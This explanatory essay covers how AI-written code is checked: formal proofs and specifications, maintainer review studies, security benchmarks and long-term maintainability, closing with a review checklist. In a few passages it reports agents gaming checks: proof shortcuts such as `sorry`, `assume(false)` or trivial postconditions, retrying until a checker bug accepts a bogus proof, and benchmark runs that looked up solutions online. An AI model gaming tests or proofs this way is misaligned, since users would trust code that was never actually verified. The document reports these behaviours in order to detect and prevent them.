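The benchmark CLEVER tests all three skills on 161 short problems in Lean. In its original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed one problem from start to finish, with a limit of ten minutes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer models working as agents, and the best result was 59 problems by CLEVER's own scoring.

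Most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. CLEVER accepts a specification only if the model proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person, and 80 of the 161 references were wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. A frequent error was writing "and" where the rule needed "if … then". The descriptions of another 13 problems could reasonably be read in two ways. When Sosso and colleagues let the agents use their own specifications and excluded four impossible problems, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 96%. That figure depends on the agents' judgement that their specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's work and found its judgements reliable.

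The agents had also proved programs correct against many of the faulty references, including 34 by Claude. A completed proof is therefore weak evidence that a specification is right, even one written by a person.

Larger proofs now take much less human work too. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. People still need to read the main theorem, but they don't need to read most of the other lines. If an agent writes a wrong specification for an internal function and it conflicts with another part of the kernel, the proof of the main theorem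 fails.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude converted existing random tests into specifications and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. The proofs are impressive, but they do little to test whether models can capture intent, because no user wants a memory error and so nobody had to work out what each library's users wanted.

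### Writing the right specification

Agarwal and colleagues tested that skill separately, with 581 problems from programming competitions. They ran each specification on the official tests and on inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51 to 58%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could already program correctly. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures, so running a specification on examples is better than asking a model to judge it.

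*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower score of 28% for the best model from late 2025. But a specification got credit only if a model could also prove, in Rocq, that the specification accepted every correct example. Even specifications written by experts passed that stage at most 30% of the time, so the 28% mostly reflects how hard the proofs were for those models.

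*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to everyday programming, with formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram because it calculates the plot's edges from only some of the points. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a box so large that the histogram shrank to a dot would also satisfy the specification.

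Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the issues from their ordinary descriptions and 95% when it also had the correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than with the descriptions alone. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

Some of the gain from 85% to 95% may come from extra information rather than formal logic. The researchers adjusted their specifications so that any program meeting them would pass the benchmark's tests, and some of those tests require things the issues don't mention. They did check that the specifications didn't give away the fix. The result still suggests that an agent's proof against its own specification adds little unless someone else checks that specification.

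A specification can be less reliable if the agent writes it after the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models both a requirement and a faulty program. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. When a specification let a faulty program through, it was usually because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. As with tests, it is safer to have the specification written in a session that can't see the code.

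### Where faults turned up in verified software

Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports that in early 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan used a Claude agent to look for bugs in a program verified with Lean. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't stop searching because the code was verified. Across 105 million runs on random and malformed inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside that code.

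The first bug was in the part of the program that opens archive files, which had no proofs. This code did not check the size a file listed for its contents, so a 156-byte file that falsely listed billions of gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in one of the tools, Lean's runtime, which is the supporting code behind every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and can write far more data than fits. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

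The theorem also leaves a gap in the specification, because a pair of functions that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The specification needs further requirements, such as agreement with the published zlib format, to rule that out.

Older studies found faults in similar places. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, on randomly generated programs. As Gopinathan recounts, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that each run across several computers. Most were in or around the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The rest were in the specifications and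 the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

Faults in the proof checker are the most worrying, because they could make any proof worthless. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's checks by exploiting a bug in its kernel. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood three days later, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another bug that let a bogus proof appear with check marks beside it.

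Such bugs are rare, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof may find one by chance. Cruder shortcuts are easier to detect. Bursuc and colleagues screened for the Lean command `sorry`, which leaves a gap in a proof, and for `assume(false)`, from which anything follows. They also kept models from replacing a postcondition with "true". A user can search for `sorry` and `assume(false)`, compare the specification with the version they approved, and run the proof through an updated or independent checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on the claim that Lean has checked it. Ordinary tests of the whole program are still worth running because they can cover parts that the proof leaves out.

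### Will most software come with a proof?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, because models would write proofs cheaply and people would want more assurance about code that models had written. If a model wrote a nonsensical proof, the checker would reject it and the model would try again. This is a favourable case for verifier's law, because the check is exact and takes no human time. Less than a year later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wrote that it was hard to deny that Kleppmann's prediction had come true.

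Keles isn't reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things and such systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right model and assumptions. They also say that translating a program into logic helps even if the proof is never finished, because it forces people and models to state what they assume. One Anthropic engineer got 16 sets of bug fixes from asking Claude to do this.

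Sceptics answer that most requirements are hard to state formally. An interface may be confusing, an outside service may change, or customers may not know what they want. Lahiri, who is hopeful about formal specifications, asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

The 500 specifications by Ma and colleagues answer the strongest version of this objection well, because they cover ordinary maintenance of real projects. But tests could already score these issues, and the researchers could see the correct fix for each one. They also had to assume that each specification matched the intent, that existing functions behaved as described, and that the Python fix behaved the same as the version they had proved. They tested the last two assumptions on many inputs but could not prove them.

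The optimists seem right that the effort of producing proofs is no longer the main obstacle to verifying small, self-contained programs. The sceptics also seem right that much of the work remains even when proofs are easy to produce. If half of a program's failures come from misread requirements, even a perfect proof can prevent only the other half.

### Software that suits proof

Proof works best when the specification is short and stable, the number of possible inputs is huge, and a rare failure would do serious damage. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems as examples of software that people had verified before AI reduced the work involved. Many other programs have at least one part or property worth proving.

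| Software | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Reader for network messages | It accepts exactly the messages that the formal description allows, and no message crashes it | Whether the description matches the published standard |
| Faster version of an existing function | It gives the same output as the slow version on every permitted input | Mistakes that the slow version already made |
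| Refund program | No refund is negative or exceeds what the customer paid | Who should get a refund, and how much |
| Game | Loading a saved game restores the same position | Whether anyone enjoys playing it |

Random tests can check the same two limits in the refund program, but a proof covers every possible order. The owner of the rule can read the limits in a minute. The refund amounts still need the tests agreed with the owner.

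## Reviewing for requirements that nobody wrote down

A refund program can pass every test agreed with the rule's owner, come with a proof that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, and still be a change the company shouldn't accept. It is insecure if a customer can see a stranger's refund by entering the stranger's order number. It fits badly with the rest of the code if it has its own copy of the company's rounding function, because a later correction to one copy won't reach the other. The change is too broad if the agent also renamed variables in a dozen unrelated files. The program is hard to read if the whole rule sits in one function of 200 lines, and slow if it loads every past order to process one cancellation. None of these faults alters the amount of a refund, so tests of the amount can't detect them.

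Users rarely write such requirements down because a colleague would take them for granted. In open-source projects, maintainers enforce them. A contributor sends a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), and a maintainer merges it or sends it back. These decisions are the best available measure of the requirements that tests leave out.

### METR's study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR compared automatic tests with maintainers' judgement. It paid four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the flawed tests described earlier; 265 had passed those tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would real contributions, without knowing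 whether a person or a model had written each change. They ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

Reviewers aren't consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

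If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. METR counts patches that failed the tests as rejected, which it considers fair because it found only one issue in 27 where a patch that a maintainer would merge had failed the tests.

Adjusted for inconsistent reviews, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, even with the adjustment.

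The adjustment assumes that every human patch the maintainers rejected was good, and that they never accept a bad one. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the model's patches were good, not 50%. Other features of the study make the models look worse than they are. The human patches had already been through review, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and lower every adjusted rate.

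Some patches were rejected mainly because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't resolve the issue, even though they had passed its tests. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more rejections for code quality offset most of that drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

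METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. All five models are now more than a year old. The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. METR also reports what it calls weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers improved more slowly than test scores. The difference is no longer significant when only the best model of each period counts.

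### How FrontierCode grades a change

Having maintainers review every new model's work is too slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to record maintainers' judgement once and apply it automatically. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would check in a pull request.

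Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A maintainer would refuse a change that fails a blocking criterion, for example because it gives a wrong result, breaks a feature or alters files that the task doesn't concern. Non-blocking criteria cover things like style and readability. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. One that meets them all gets a weighted share of the points for everything it does well, so a correct change in clumsy style might score 0.7. Because failing solutions score 0 and no solution can score more than 1, the share of solutions that meet all the blocking criteria is at least as high as the average score.

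Two of the checks are easy to copy. A scope check compares the changed files with a list of permitted ones and limits the number of changed lines. A language model can also check that the changes stay inside a particular function.

The other is to run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Suppose the refund program wrongly counts the 14 days from the order, and an agent changes it to count from the delivery. The agent adds the late-delivery test from earlier, in which a customer cancels 10 days after delivery but 15 days after the order. The old program refuses this refund, so the test fails on the old code and passes on the new. A test in which the customer cancels on day 3 passes on both, so it provides no evidence that the agent fixed anything. The error message also matters, because a test that calls a function the agent has just added will fail on the old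 code whatever it checks.

Good work can also fail fixed tests because it uses different names from the tests, as happened with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues therefore use a language model to adapt the tests to the names and wording in each solution before running them.

### Two warnings that look the same

One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project that printed its warnings in many different places. The agent had to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that sends a warning to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages, and adds the prefix "warning:". It then had to use the helper for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and there are two ways to handle them:

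```cpp
// The whole warning goes through the helper
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Some references may stop working.\n";

// Only the first line goes through the helper
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some references may stop working.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same two lines today. Suppose the maintainers later change the helper to write warnings to a file. With the first version, the whole warning goes to the file. With the second, only the first line does, and the other still appears on the screen, where nobody can tell what it refers to. A test that compares today's output can't distinguish the two versions.

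Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, which scored zero because it failed a blocking criterion. This seems harsh for a fault a maintainer could fix in a minute, although the request did say to use the helper for every warning. A zero on FrontierCode can therefore mean anything from a program that doesn't work to one that needs a small edit.

### FrontierCode scores from June to November

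In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison.

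These scores don't form a single trend, because the versions aren't comparable. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which lists version 2.0 separately. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on this harder version, and the open model Kimi K3 scored 26 points lower, dropping from 44.2% to 17.7%. Only the increase from 45.5% to 49.1% within version 2.0 clearly reflects a better model.

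Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent finds and fixes both.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which qualities buyers look for in such tools. It keeps the tasks private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking whether the criteria are reasonable. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent measurement. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because the reviewers found faults in the original. Many human contributions might therefore score zero too, and 49.1% is hard to interpret without a human baseline like METR's 68%.

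### Code that works and is insecure

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed that working code is often unsafe. In BaxBench, models build the server side of web applications, which the researchers then attack. SusVibes turns past security fixes in Python projects into tasks for agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BaxBench researchers found that even the leading reasoning models of the time wrote applications that attackers could exploit.

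*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested six newer models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. An agent had to rewrite the vulnerable function, the whole file or a larger part of the project from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. The models produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

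One task was to write a Java service that imports an archive uploaded by a user. Each file in the archive contains settings in YAML, a text format. By default, the Java library that reads YAML lets the text specify which kinds of object the program should create, so an attacker can upload a file that makes the server create dangerous objects. Kimi K3 used the default and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of the import but failed all 4 security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting, which accepts only plain data, and their code passed both sets of tests. A reviewer who knows about the default can find this fault in one line of code.

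The success rate depends heavily on the type of weakness:

| Weakness | What the code has to do | Working and secure, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Check that data fits before copying it | 34% |
| Injection | Keep a user's text from running as a command | 24% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18% |
| Requests to other servers | Refuse forbidden addresses | 2% |
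| Information exposure | Leave private data out of replies | 1% |

A careful programmer checks the size of data out of habit. But an agent may have no way to find out whether company policy allows a reply to include a customer's address. The refund page that shows strangers' orders is the same kind of failure, and a user can prevent it with one sentence about who may see which orders.

These rates don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task contained a known trap and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes. Some models also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability, which is less likely to happen in a private project. But the security tests check only for particular weaknesses, so code that passes may have others.

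### Faults copied from the code next door

Sun and colleagues studied how existing code affects what agents write. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred, deleted the code there and had agents write it again. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere. In one copy of the project, most of that code was secure, for instance because it checked the size of incoming data before copying it. In the other, most of it lacked such checks.

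GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the old memory error 91% of the time when the nearby code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. The average drop across five models was 35 points. The experiment covers only five projects, which the researchers chose because they contained similar code that an agent might copy, so the effect is probably smaller in most work. In web applications where the nearby code was unrelated to the task, insecure code lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no nearby code.

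This is a problem for anyone who wants new code to match existing code. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the style of the existing web applications, the loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9 points for one model, GLM-5.3. The same instruction also increased the benefit from secure neighbours. Users should check that an existing file is worth copying before they tell an agent to follow it.

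### Whether quality holds over many changes

Most benchmarks begin each task with code written by people, but an agent that works on a project for months mostly builds on code it wrote itself. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs from scratch and extend them in three to eight steps. The agents never saw the tests or knew the next step in advance. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every old and new test at only 14.8% of the steps, and no model got through a whole program without a failure.

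The researchers also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complicated, which they call erosion. Each function gets a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and two with 5 paths and 25 lines each. The weights are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200 / 250, or 80%. If the programmer splits the large function into four with 5 paths and 25 lines each, erosion falls to zero.

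Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It increased over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the human projects. Repeated or needlessly long code made up 44% of the agents' programs and 19% of the human ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents were adding whole features to small new programs, while many of the human projects were large and well established.

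A high erosion score matters only if the code is harder to work on later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agent-written code makes later work harder. They emptied some of the functions in a project and had an agent fill them in again. The new code had to pass the project's existing tests. An agent then worked on the next issue twice, starting once from the agent's version and once from the human one. On most benchmarks, the four models did worse with the agent's version, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64% of those it was the one that started from human code.

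Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted these failures better than standard measures of complexity, which generally did not predict them. Some of the gap may have another cause: the human code and its later fix are public, so a model may have memorized how they fit together.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Agents completed the new task and kept all earlier features working 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code, but 19.6% when they started from their own.

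Nearly all of this loss came from faults the agents had already left in their code. In 68% of cases, that code was failing tests from earlier tasks before the new task began, and the agents almost never fixed it. In the remaining cases, they succeeded 56.6% of the time with their own code and 54.3% with the developers', a difference that could easily be chance.

The two studies disagree about code that passes all its earlier tests. Patel and colleagues found that such code can still cause trouble, especially in refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage, but their projects were small, with a median of about 1,700 lines, and a typical change affected 17 lines. Their result also doesn't rule out a small effect, because the difference on the new task alone could be anything from 4 points worse to 1 point better. For small changes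 by current models, keeping every earlier test passing seems more important than improving how the code looks. This is less certain for large projects or dozens of changes.

### When reviewers disagree and AI maintains the code

Maintainers' verdicts may partly reflect taste, since those in METR's baseline rejected about a third of the changes that their projects had merged. But the 24-point gap remains after adjusting for those rejections. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of human patches met that standard, while the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. If most of the rejections had been over minor details, the looser standard should have removed much of the gap.

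Another objection is that people won't read most code in future, so it needn't be pleasant to read. METR accepts that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can often work as well with another agent's code as with a person's. This is a good argument against rejecting a change because of its variable names.

Having an agent maintain the code doesn't excuse the other faults. An attacker can exploit an insecure import whether a person or an agent maintains it. An agent that corrects one copy of the rounding function can miss the other, as a person can. Agents also copy what they find, so a check missing from existing code is likely to be missing from new code too. Whoever is responsible for the refund rule still needs to be able to find it in the code and confirm that it is right, even if an agent wrote every line.

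### What guidelines and a second round can fix

Written guidelines help, but models given general ones still often fail to write what maintainers want. The best models score below 50% on FrontierCode, even though its prompts include the project's rules for testing, formatting and style, like those that many projects keep in a file for agents. None of the rules for the C++ project covered multi-line warnings, and no maintainer could list every such case in advance.

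Security reminders have a larger effect. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the number of working solutions fell only slightly. The reminder closed about a third of the gap between working code and secure code for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fifth to a quarter of it for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, and less than a tenth for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It did little to reduce vulnerabilities involving information exposure or requests to other servers, presumably because a general reminder doesn't specify what is private.

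Instructions about code quality can make a model's code pass all its tests less often. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across models, such instructions made the programs better at the start but generally didn't slow their decline. It therefore makes sense to schedule a separate clean-up after every few changes and then rerun all the tests.

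None of these studies measured what happens when a reviewer sends a change back with comments, which is how human contributors usually get theirs accepted. Some indirect evidence suggests that a second round would help. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability 70% of the time. They evidently had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it while writing. If an agent repaired every flaw it recognised, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that were insecure when it worked next to insecure code would fall from 58% to about 17%. This estimate is optimistic, because repairs can fail and the experiment doesn't show how often agents raise false alarms about sound code.

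Having a different model review the code may catch more, because models miss different problems. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5 alone solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, but at least one of the six models did so for 44%. A user who ran all six couldn't get the full 44%, because they wouldn't have the experiment's hidden tests to identify the secure solution.

### A review checklist

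These checks add to the time a delegated task takes, so a throwaway script may need only the first few. Anything that handles money or other people's data needs all of them. An agent can do most of the searching, but a person has to decide who may see what and whether a change was part of the request.

| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Run every test from earlier tasks | Any failure, even in a feature that the request didn't mention |
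| Read the list of changed files | A file that the request gives no reason to change |
| Run the agent's new tests on the old code | They pass, or fail only because a new function is missing |
| Log in as one customer and ask for another's order | The order appears |
| Read what the program sends back and what it records | Addresses, passwords or other data that the recipient doesn't need |
| Follow text from outside to each command, file name and parser | The program uses the text unchecked, or leaves a parser on its default settings |
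| Ask which existing code the agent used as its model, and review that too | The same check is missing in both places |
| Search for the old mistake in related code | The agent fixed it in one place and left it in another |
| Search for existing functions that do the same job | Two copies of one rule |
| Imagine one likely change, such as a limit of 30 days instead of 14 | The change needs edits in several places |
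| Ask a colleague to find the rule in the code and explain it | They can't, or they explain a different rule |
| Run the program on ten times as much data | It takes a hundred times as long |
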